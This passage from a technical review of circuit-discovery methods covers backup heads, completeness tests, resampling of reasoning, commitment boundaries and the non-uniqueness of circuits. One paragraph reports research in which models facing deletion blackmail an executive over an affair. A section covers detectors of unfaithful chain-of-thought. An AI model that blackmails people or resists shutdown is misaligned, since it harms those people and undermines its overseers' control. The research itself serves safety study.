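Using both noising and denoising would recover many of these heads, but not every backup. One backup had a noising effect of 0.05 and an interaction of −0.07, so its denoising effect was about 0.12. Neither effect stands out, but the noising effect rose to 0.31 once the researchers had switched off the name movers. Another backup normally made the right name less likely, but began to make it more likely after the name movers were switched off.

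Interactions also complicate the test of removing a whole circuit. Patching all 144 heads with corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but patching only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The heads outside the circuit supported the right name when the circuit was intact but the wrong name when it was patched. A large drop after removal therefore doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

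Benchmarks built from known programs largely avoid this problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interactions in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from such programs. A search method can recover those circuits perfectly and still miss backups in a trained language model.

### Searching again after a failure

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned Wang and colleagues' discovery of the backups into a general procedure. The researcher chooses a set S of main components, and the method scores every other head u:

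growth(u) = effect of removing u after S is gone − effect of removing u while S is present

The effect measures how much the output probabilities change, so the method can be applied without knowing the right answer. An irrelevant head scores about 0 and a dormant backup head scores high. Gong and colleagues prove that these two kinds of head can have identical activations, gradients and removal effects in the intact model.

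In a test on the Mary-and-John task with the three name movers as S, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when S was a different set of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much damage their removal does.

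The eight highest-ranked heads also accounted for much of the repair. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held these eight at their original outputs so that they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. Adding the eight to a circuit without backups reduced the gap between the circuit's and the model's responses to losing the name movers from 0.47 to 0.24. For Wang and colleagues' full circuit, the gap was 0.30. However, this tests only one of the 67 million knockouts that their definition of completeness covers.

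On eight other models, heads chosen this way completed circuits for repeated text better than random heads did. On three of the eight, they did no better than simply adding the model's next-strongest induction heads. The method also requires the researcher to already know the main components, and it finds only the backups for the failure of those components.

### Witnesses

Holding a backup component fixed can also reveal the importance of the component it would replace. In *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

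In a model, witnesses are components that the researcher pins to their values from the original run so that they cannot compensate for a patch upstream. Suppose a main head adds 3 to the score for "no", and a later backup adds 3 only if the main head fails. Noising the main head leaves the score unchanged because the backup adds the missing 3. If the researcher pins the backup at its original value of 0, the same patch lowers the score by 3.

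When Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over random sets of witnesses, the order of the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit changed. Under ordinary noising, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the primary name movers 0.14. With averaging, the primaries scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the June study, which used different corrupted prompts.

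Pinning doesn't work in every case. In the OR gate above, A₂ is already 1 in the clean run, so B stays at 1 when A₁ fails, even if A₂ is pinned. Only patching both inputs together reveals their importance. Pinning can also hide real effects. The S-inhibition heads work mainly by redirecting the name movers' attention, so pinning the name movers would make the S-inhibition heads look unimportant.

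### Learning which sets matter

JuntaLearner, the search method from the same paper, patches whole sets of heads and can also pin witnesses. It gives every head a score and repeats these steps:

1. Draw several sets of k heads at random, favouring heads with higher scores.
2. Overwrite each set with corrupted values in a clean run, pin any chosen witnesses, and measure how far the logit difference falls.
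3. Adjust the scores to favour heads whose inclusion makes the fall larger.
4. Reduce k as training goes on. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, k goes from 142 to 71, 43, 21 and finally 7.

A large set may contain both a main head and its backups, so patching the whole set reveals their joint effect. The smaller sets help separate the heads that matter from the others. JuntaLearner then ranks the heads using the gradients from the whole run.

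Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared it with patching one head at a time on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The five tasks included the Mary-and-John task, two-digit addition and keeping track of which object is in which box. Besides faithfulness, they measured "kill", the share of the behaviour that disappears when they patch the circuit itself:

kill = (m(model) − m(circuit patched)) / (m(model) − m(all heads patched))

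By this formula, the 26-head circuit in the June study would score 4.75 / 3.68, or about 1.29.

A circuit can score well on kill because it contains heads that the model needs for almost everything. The third measure, "net", subtracts the damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average over the other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

Suppose removing a hypothetical parity circuit gives a kill of 0.9 on parity and 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 on four other tasks. The negative value counts as 0, so the average damage to the other tasks is 0.25 and net is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65.

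Faithfulness tests don't penalise a circuit for including paths unrelated to its task. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, note that a circuit for repeating text can include paths for arithmetic if some of the example texts contain sums. Still, a low net score is not always a fault. The Mary-and-John circuit uses induction heads that other tasks also need, and leaving them out would make it less complete.

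The table shows scores averaged over the 15 combinations of model and task. Each score is itself an average over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight. Values above 1 count as 1.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
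| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner performed about as well as patching one head at a time. Choosing the best setting for each task and measure gave it a clearer lead, but that choice biases the comparison in its favour. Its speed on large models is a stronger argument for it. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while exact patching took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, however, it was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

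Starting with large sets improved all three scores on all three models, which suggests that the interactions matter. Pinning all eligible heads as witnesses lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama, while on Qwen3 it raised net but lowered kill and faithfulness. In GPT-2, witnesses put the name movers above their backups but did not produce better circuits, perhaps because pinning also blocks indirect effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say they lack a principled account of when witnesses help. They also acknowledge that their main experiments covered only attention heads and that they ran a single untuned setting on the MIB benchmark.

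### When the metric decides the winner

Matryoshka Attribution had higher faithfulness than JuntaLearner's standard setting in 8 of the 15 combinations, but lower kill in 12 and lower net in 13. Each method does best on the test that resembles its training. Matryoshka Attribution learns by patching everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner learns by patching the circuit itself, as kill does.

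On Qwen3, EAP-IG matched the best methods on the kill metric for four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. On those three, patching its top heads damaged the other tasks more than the task it was supposed to explain.

The same faithfulness scores can favour different rankings of components, depending on how much weight small circuits get. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two rankings of Qwen3's components on subject-verb agreement. The first recovered the behaviour with very small circuits. The second recovered nothing until its circuits included about 1% of the components, and its larger circuits overshot the full model. The second ranking scored better on CPR, 1.01 to 0.94, and narrowly better on CMD. When small circuits counted for more, the first scored better, 0.76 to 0.59.

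Gong and colleagues found a similar conflict between tests of completeness. Choosing the heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed, regardless of their importance before, reduced the gap in the circuit's response to 0.18, compared with 0.24 for their own method. But removing those heads along with the name movers disturbed unrelated text more than three times as much, and matched the effect of removing the known backups less closely.

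The way researchers switch components off matters too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices behind any such test:

- the size of the units, such as whole heads or single neurons
- whether to patch nodes, edges or longer branches
- the replacement value, such as zeros, averages or values from another prompt
- all token positions or only some
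- noising or denoising
- patching the circuit or everything outside it

Each published method in the comparison differed from every other in at least one of these choices. A faithfulness of 87% therefore describes a circuit together with a particular way of removing the rest of the model.

### Statistical tests

A high score may also be less impressive than it looks if many random circuits would get it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the usual scores with statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Three of the tests are strict:

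- **Equivalence:** the circuit should score higher than the model on about half of the prompts and lower on the other half.
- **Independence:** after removal of the circuit, the remaining model's score on each prompt should be unrelated to the intact model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added.

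Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. A circuit for repeated text in a small transformer passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for documenting Python functions passed only minimality. The Mary-and-John circuit and GPT-2's circuit for completing a range of years passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the Mary-and-John circuit and about half from the year-range circuit with little loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in the Mary-and-John circuit mattered, because a necessary head can still have unnecessary edges.

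The circuits did much better in comparisons with random circuits. The Mary-and-John circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. For all four circuits found in trained models, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the same number of random edges outside it.

Shi and colleagues found that removing the whole model could do less damage than removing only the Mary-and-John circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found the same with heads. In Shi and colleagues' tests, this happened when they replaced the removed parts with values from corrupted prompts, but not when they used zeros. They conclude that a large effect from removal is not enough to show that a circuit is good.

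Failing the independence test means that the rest of the model still carries information about the task. Passing is weaker evidence, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests whenever the data don't show a difference. A small sample or an insensitive test therefore makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would pass a bad circuit.

### Before calling a circuit complete

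A researcher with a proposed circuit for the parity verdict could reasonably call it complete, within stated limits, if it passed these tests:

1. Noising and denoising searches both find nothing important outside the circuit.
2. The circuit and the model respond alike when the researcher switches off the same parts of both. The parts should include whole functional groups and the most damaging sets that a greedy search can find, because random sets can easily miss a backup.
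3. After the main components are gone, no head or MLP layer outside the circuit becomes much more important. If one does, the researcher should hold it at its original output and check whether the verdict then fails.
4. With the whole circuit gone, the rest of the model has no preference for the right verdict, and its score is unrelated to the intact model's.
5. The circuit does better on these tests than random circuits of the same size.
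6. The results hold for other corrupted prompts, other replacement values and new random seeds.

Damage to other tasks measures how specific a circuit is to its task rather than whether the circuit is missing anything, so it belongs in a separate report.

The Mary-and-John circuit does not meet this standard. Greedy searches found knockouts that affected the circuit and the model very differently, and the model still carried information about the answer with the circuit removed. Even a circuit that passed every test could be missing a backup that activates only under a combination of knockouts nobody tried. Any claim of completeness should therefore name the components, prompts and knockouts tested.

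## How can a circuit cover a decision that forms over many tokens?

The circuits described so far explain a single forward pass, usually the one that produces the answer. In the parity task, Qwen3-4B runs about 43 passes before it writes the verdict. A circuit for the last pass might contain only a head that copies "odd" from the line above and an MLP layer that turns it into "no". It could be faithful and complete for that pass and still leave out the addition, which happened in earlier passes.

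### The unrolled graph

A graph of the whole response contains one copy of the forward-pass graph for each token. The copies sit side by side in the order the model wrote the tokens, with the layers running from bottom to top. Two kinds of edge connect the copies.

One kind of edge runs through attention. At every position, the program stores each head's keys and values in the KV cache, and later passes attend to them. These edges never lead down to an earlier layer. If layer 30 computes, at the total's position, that 19 is odd, later positions can get this from the cache only in layer 31 and above.

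The other kind runs through the tokens the model writes. The program picks a token at the top of one copy and feeds it in at the bottom of the next, so the token is a node of its own. Once the model has written "odd", every layer of the later passes can use it. But a token can carry at most about 17 bits, because it is one choice among 151,669.

For Qwen3-4B, 43 copies of the graph have about 30 million edges, not counting edges between positions. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue that this level of detail is too fine for models that take their own output as input, and they use sentences as their units instead.

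### Changing the activations but not the words

*MEMENTO* (2026) tested the attention route by changing stored activations while keeping the words the same. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to reason in blocks, write a short summary after each block, and then continue without access to the block. Normally, the model computes a summary's stored activations while it can still see the block. In a comparison run, the researchers kept each summary's wording but recomputed its activations without the block. Accuracy on a set of competition maths problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Some of the fall may have occurred because the model had never trained with summaries recomputed in this way.

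The researchers also hid a random five-digit passcode in a block. A probe recovered 65% of the digits from the activations of the next summary, whose text was unrelated to the passcode. It recovered 27% from the summary after that, which had no access to the block. Guessing would recover 10%.

Swapping activations between problems can show whether the model uses such information. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes models that answer after a row of meaningless dots. The experiment replaced the stored activations at 100 dots with those from a similar problem that had a different answer. Over 409 pairs, the swap changed the model's answer 34.7% of the time but produced the other problem's answer only 6.4% of the time. The activations at the dots clearly affect the answer, but the swap mostly disrupted it instead of transferring a new one.

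The useful activations may also be at unexpected token positions. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) reports that a model can store a conclusion at a later punctuation mark or line break. When the researchers changed one field in a prompt, updating only that field's stored activations barely affected the decision. In the parity response, the model might similarly store "odd" at the line break after 19, and a patch at "19" alone would miss it.

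A single hidden state can sometimes be enough to produce the answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) compares two runs on the same question, one with written reasoning and one that must answer directly. The researchers copy the state at one reasoning token into the last prompt position of the direct run, at the same layer. If the direct run gives the right answer, the copied state held enough to produce it. A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, notes that the direct run can answer correctly even when the written reasoning ended in a wrong answer. The test therefore shows what a state contains, but not whether the original run used it.

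### Changing the words

Resampling tests the effect of a sentence by cutting the response just before it and letting the model write a different sentence and continue to the end. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times for each sentence in 20 responses from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The responses averaged 144 sentences and came from 10 maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. They kept only replacements with a different meaning and compared the final answers:

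importance of S = KL(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with S)

For example, suppose the model answers "19" in 90% of responses that contain S and in 40% of responses that have a different sentence in its place, and answers "20" in the rest. The importance of S is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75.

In resampling, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects, whereas forced answering had given more importance to sentences that carried out calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was on course to answer 20, which is wrong, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forced answering did not, because the model had not yet done the conversion that led to the correct answer,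 19.

Resampling is informative only for sentences that the model could plausibly have written differently. Qwen3-4B would almost always write "s2 = 4 + 7 = 11" again, so resampling that line of the parity response would reveal little.

Another difficulty is that a model may return to an idea after the researcher removes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the response, then measured its effect. They studied a scenario in which a model managing company email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. In four models, statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling and had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed the executive. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues do not conclude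 that self-preservation plays no role, because they tested only what the models wrote.

They also found that experiments that insert handwritten sentences underestimate the effect of words. Handwritten doubts or ethical objections barely changed the rate of blackmail. When the model itself wrote such doubts or objections, the rate fell much further, in some cases to zero.

To test the effect of the words alone, Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, had led the model to a wrong answer that it never attributed to the hint in its reasoning. They copied the first part of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The model computed all its activations in these runs without the hint, so only the copied words could carry the hint's influence. The more sentences they copied, the more often the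 model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. This is the reverse of the *MEMENTO* experiment, and together the two experiments suggest that both the words and the activations can affect an answer.

### Blocking attention

Researchers can also block later tokens from attending to a sentence. Bogdan and colleagues did this for one sentence at a time, in every head and layer, while keeping the text fixed. They then measured how the token probabilities changed in each later sentence.

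The effect of hiding a passage depends on which later tokens lose access to it. *Positions Are Not Facts* warns that tokens processed while the passage was visible still carry its influence. If a researcher blocked only the verdict's attention to "19", the states at "odd" would still reflect the total. Bogdan and colleagues avoided this by blocking attention from all later tokens. Even then, the word "odd" would remain in the text, so the verdict might not change. They acknowledge that blocking attention puts the model in a situation that never occurred in training.

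| Method | What the researcher changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | One sentence, and everything the model writes after it | The earlier text |
| Copying reasoning into a new prompt | The prompt, and so the stored activations | The copied words |
| Blocking attention | What later tokens can read from one sentence | All the words |
| Patching stored activations | Activations at chosen positions | The words at those positions |

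The methods therefore measure different effects and need not agree. Bogdan and colleagues measured the effect of one sentence on another by resampling and by blocking, and found an average correlation of only 0.20 between the two measures, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, given the noise in resampling.

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz found even less agreement in a five-day project on court cases. They had models reason about 92 invented cases and reach a verdict of "guilty" or "innocent", and they focused on 18 cases where the verdict varied between runs. In the examples they examined closely, sentences that scored high on one measure of importance rarely scored high on another. The most important sentences under resampling were mostly recalled facts rather than plans. The attention a sentence received correlated at only 0.23 with its importance under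 resampling. They judged the overlap between measures by eye. They also used different models for resampling and for removing sentences, which could account for some of the disagreement.

### The commitment boundary

If the answer settles in one sentence, a researcher could start looking for a circuit there. Scalena and colleagues define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise in confidence. This boundary differs from the commitment time in the parity task, which depends on when the preferred answer last changes.

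To test the boundary, Scalena and colleagues changed some numbers by at most 5 each in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition problems, then forced the model to give a new answer.

| Numbers changed | Answer kept, changes up to the boundary | Answer kept, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier numbers clearly matter more, but the two tests were not equally hard for the model. When Scalena and colleagues changed the later numbers, the model could still read the correct reasoning before the boundary. When they changed the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no chance to notice the errors. Changing half the later numbers still changed 28% of answers, so the later text can affect the answer, and Scalena and colleagues caution against treating it as useless.

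The computation can also begin before the boundary. In the parity response, confidence might jump at the total, but the total depends on the two partial sums before it.

In the court cases, JeaniceK and colleagues forced the model to give a verdict after each sentence of its reasoning and found that its preference sometimes reversed late in the reasoning. The preference also shifted with the evidence, moving towards "guilty" after a sentence about the quantity of drugs and back towards neutral after the defendant's explanation. This is consistent with a decision that is still open to revision, but the cases were chosen because their verdicts varied, which makes late reversals more likely.

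### Comparing circuits with the written reasoning

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, use circuits to flag written reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Their method has four steps:

1. In each sentence, select a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
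2. Build an attribution graph for those tokens, and compress it into a single vector with a small neural network.
3. Represent the written sentence by a second vector, the average of the model's layer-15 states over its tokens.
4. Join the sentences into two graphs, one for each kind of vector, and measure the distance between the graphs. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

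Shen and colleagues trained the method on examples that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. On reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy was 69% to 78% on four datasets, better than every earlier method they tested. Another method, which traces every token, ran out of memory on two of the four, which illustrates how much memory a full unrolled graph would need. Detectors transferred poorly between algebra problems and other subjects, in both directions.

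The labels are a weak point because people assigned them from visible signs in the reasoning rather than from knowledge of the model's computation. The method also doesn't produce a circuit for the whole response. It connects sentences by their order and the similarity of their vectors, without testing whether one sentence affects another.

### A proposed experiment for the parity task

The following is a proposed design for patching before and after commitment time, an experiment that Zhang and colleagues left to future work.

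The response to be patched has a total of 19, the question "Is the sum even?" and the verdict "no". Patches come from three other responses. One has a total of 18, one has the question "Is the sum odd?", and one has both changes. The numbers being added are the same as before, except that the last is 7 for a total of 19 and 6 for a total of 18, so all four responses should have the same number of tokens. The table gives the expected verdict after each patch, depending on what the patched state represents.

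| What the state represents | From total 18, "even?" | From total 19, "odd?" | From total 18, "odd?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict | yes | yes | no |
| Whether the total is odd | yes | no | yes |
| Which question the prompt asked | no | yes | yes |
| None of these | no | no | no |

A state that holds both the question and whether the total is odd would give the same results as one that holds the verdict. Telling the two apart would take narrower patches, for example to single heads or directions.

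The researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Compute δ at every token of the original response and find the commitment time.
2. At each position from about ten tokens before that time until just before the answer, replace the residual stream with the state from the same position in another response, one layer at a time.
3. Continue the response in two ways. In one, force the original words up to "Verdict:". In the other, supply only the labels and punctuation, and let the model fill in the numbers, "odd" or "even", and the verdict.
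4. Record δ and the final verdict, and check that "yes" and "no" together still have nearly all the probability at the last position.

Both continuations preserve the five-line format. If the verdict changes in both, the stored activations can change it without any change in the words. If it changes only when the model fills in the values, the patch probably acts by changing a written word, such as "even". As a control, the researcher would patch from a response with a total of 21 and the original question, which should leave the verdict at "no".

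If the decision forms at commitment time, patches before then should match the row for the total or the question, and patches from then on should match the row for the verdict. If it forms earlier, patches should already match the verdict row several tokens before commitment time. δ would then lag behind the decision, perhaps because "Verdict: no" is an unlikely continuation in the middle of a calculation.

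To test whether the decision is still open, the researcher would instead leave everything up to commitment time intact and replace a later "odd" with "even". If the verdict changes to match the new word, the earlier preference had not settled the decision. In the stricter rerun, the average lead was 3.5 tokens, so "odd" would usually come too early for this test. The comparison task, with a lead of 13.7 tokens, leaves more room for the replacement.

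A patch that has no effect would be harder to interpret. The model might still use an unpatched copy of the verdict at another position when computing later tokens. This could also explain why the final answer almost never changed when Han and colleagues replaced a single layer-20 state in Qwen3.5-4B. The researcher should therefore repeat the test, patching all response positions up to that point at once.

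In the main parity condition, δ changed sign 4.3 times per response on average, so patches at commitment time can also be compared with patches at an early, strong preference that later reversed. If the early patches transfer the verdict just as well, commitment time has no special role in forming the decision.

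## Is there one correct circuit to find?

More than one circuit may pass every test of completeness. The circuit may also change with the prompt, and finding the best one may take more computation than is practical. How serious these problems are depends partly on the units the researcher uses to build the circuit.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested whether circuits are unique in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR is the two-number version of the parity task, since a+b is odd when exactly one of a and b is odd.

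The researchers ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted each neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and using interchange interventions to look for it in the network. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that "a or b" is true and "a and b" is false, or checking separately for "a but not b" and "b but not a". They tried two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

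As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training one network on up to four logic gates at once lowered this number, perhaps because the network then had fewer spare neurons.

The count of 85 circuits is probably inflated. Adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit can produce another perfect circuit, and the researchers checked only whether circuits gave the right outputs, not whether they responded correctly to knockouts. But the 159 matches had passed every interchange intervention, and the researchers had already discarded redundant matches. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. With an OR gate, for example, two faithful circuits of the same size can each include a different input.

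The researchers acknowledge that tiny networks trained on logic gates differ greatly from language models. Still, a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The researchers also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that posit different entities but make the same predictions.

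### Maps that can fit any algorithm

An interchange intervention needs a map from the model's activations to the variables of the proposed algorithm. Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation, which changes only the directions along which the researcher swaps values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that with no limit on the map, any algorithm matches any network, provided that:

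- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer
- at every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task

Because every input produces distinct activations, the map can work as a lookup table. In the parity task, it could pair the activations for each set of four numbers with the count of odd ones and select activations that lead to the matching verdict. The test would then suggest that Qwen3-4B counts odd numbers even if the model adds the numbers instead.

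The researchers then trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models, using the Mary-and-John task. Their proposed algorithm had one inner variable, for the order of the names. The maps matched the algorithm perfectly even in randomly initialized models. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely.

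Testing on new inputs can expose such a map. The nonlinear maps worked on unseen prompts but failed when the test prompts contained only names absent from the training data. Testing on held-out prompts is therefore not enough if they share details with the training data that a map could have memorised.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion, that a network does implement any algorithm that matches it under some map, but this may explain very little. They argue that a good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether the pairs are either both matching or both mismatched. If the child does this by judging each pair and then comparing the two judgements, the child should do just as well with arrows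 in place of the faces. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict a language model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as a question about prices in another currency.

They also saw some reason to prefer linear maps, since later parts of a network can easily use information stored linearly. They knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, although some small recurrent networks store symbols that way.

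### Linear maps can mislead too

Limiting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that joins two unrelated directions. One direction separates the inputs by some property and the other changes the output, so a map that links them makes the property appear to control the output. Both directions can be active in normal use, unlike the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described.

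The plainest example is a rule that no competent model should follow, in which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject a plural one. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" would continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". In Pythia-1B, the search found a linear map under which swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the verb in this way.

A second example is harder to dismiss because researchers had considered it plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might store whether to carry a one. Moving "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should then change the answer from 91 to 81. Such a variable could not be found using rotations. Sutter and colleagues added a linear transformation of two dimensions, and the swap worked well at layer 20. But removing those two dimensions barely affected the model's addition. Accuracy was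 98.8%, compared with 99.1% when the model was intact or had random dimensions removed. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model does not use those two dimensions, because self-repair could hide some of the damage.

Another warning sign in both examples was that the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could align. A researcher who finds a "number of odd inputs" variable in the parity task could check whether its two directions align, and also remove the variable to see whether the model's verdicts become less accurate.

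Tighter limits on the map may help. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot enlarge a vector. This restriction would rule out the amplification in Sutter and colleagues' proof for linear maps, but they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when a network and an algorithm genuinely agree under corresponding interventions, this may not show where the network represents each variable.

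### Different prompts, different circuits

Searches often return a different circuit after a seemingly irrelevant change. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) ran ACDC with the same threshold, changed only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer, and got substantially different circuits. Attribution patching has no random step, but its circuits for the Mary-and-John task changed with the names in the prompts.

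The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number in at least one of them. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built circuits for toxicity and sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B from two random draws of examples. The index was 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. If each circuit had 100 edges, the two toxicity circuits would share about 87 of them and the two sycophancy circuits about 73. Steering directions built from the circuits were much more stable, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and so were their effects on behaviour. Each direction averages over many features, so the exact choice of edges hardly affects it.

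*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces the instability to three steps that any search for a sparse circuit has to take:

1. It scores components on individual prompts, and the scores vary between prompts even with exact patching.
2. It averages the scores over a limited set of prompts.
3. It keeps some components and drops the rest.

The cutoff in the last step turns small differences in edge scores into structural ones. If the cutoff is 0.1, an edge that scores 0.101 on one sample and 0.099 on another is in one circuit and missing from the other. The researchers had the resources to run exact patching only for GPT-2 small on two tasks. They also note that they counted all edges equally, so the circuits might have a stable core and a changing periphery.

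Some of the variation comes from the search method. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a method called CEAP found circuits about as faithful as those from EAP-IG, and at least as stable when the researchers resampled the data. But they had to analyse each sentence template separately because different templates activated distinct circuits, and a better search would not remove that kind of variation. Similarly, Franco and colleagues found that one name mover head in GPT-2 small used different signals depending on which name came first.

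Even so, two different subgraphs may implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) questions the common habit of treating different subgraphs as evidence of different mechanisms. For instance, a backup head and the head it replaces can do the same job, and a search may pick either.

Related tasks can also share much of a circuit. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a 58-million-parameter transformer to edit strings of symbols and found a separate circuit for each of ten operations. They then tested each circuit on the other operations. The table gives the proportion of outputs that were exactly correct.

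| Circuit | What the operation does | Correct on its own task | Correct on copying | Copy circuit correct on this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Repeats the last symbol | 93% | 83% | 0% |
| Repeat | Writes the string twice | 86% | 90% | 0% |
| Swap | Exchanges the first and last symbols | 94% | 65% | 16% |
| Shift | Moves the first symbol to the end | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Reverse | Writes the string backwards | 96% | 0% | 10% |

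The repeat circuit apparently contains most of what the model needs for copying, plus something that the copy circuit lacks. Mondorf and colleagues also merged circuits to cover operations that none of them covered alone. A circuit's boundary therefore depends partly on how the researcher defines the task. For the parity verdict, a circuit found only on sums of four numbers might be part of a larger circuit for evenness, or might include addition steps that the model doesn't need for other parity questions.

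### Searching for the best circuit

Exhaustive search for circuits is infeasible even in very small networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* used networks with at most five neurons in each hidden layer, and still had to skip every circuit that kept more than about 70% of the components. The paper cites work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on the computational hardness of interpretability questions, and suggests that this hardness may fundamentally limit what circuit research can establish.

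Hardness results usually assume that P ≠ NP, a conjecture which implies that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but can't be found efficiently. They also usually concern the worst case, so a fast search may still work well on the networks researchers care about, but it can't guarantee the best circuit for every possible network. This limit matters most for completeness, which Wang and colleagues defined over every subset of the circuit.

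*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit searches with provable guarantees, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees of stability. *Certified Circuits* ran its method 40 times with different random seeds on each of 100 image classes. Circuits for the same class had an average pairwise overlap of 0.973, and the overlap stayed above 0.95 even for the least stable classes. However, these were image models, not language models, and a method that reliably finds the same circuit could be selecting the same one from several good candidates.

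### Learned features or native neurons

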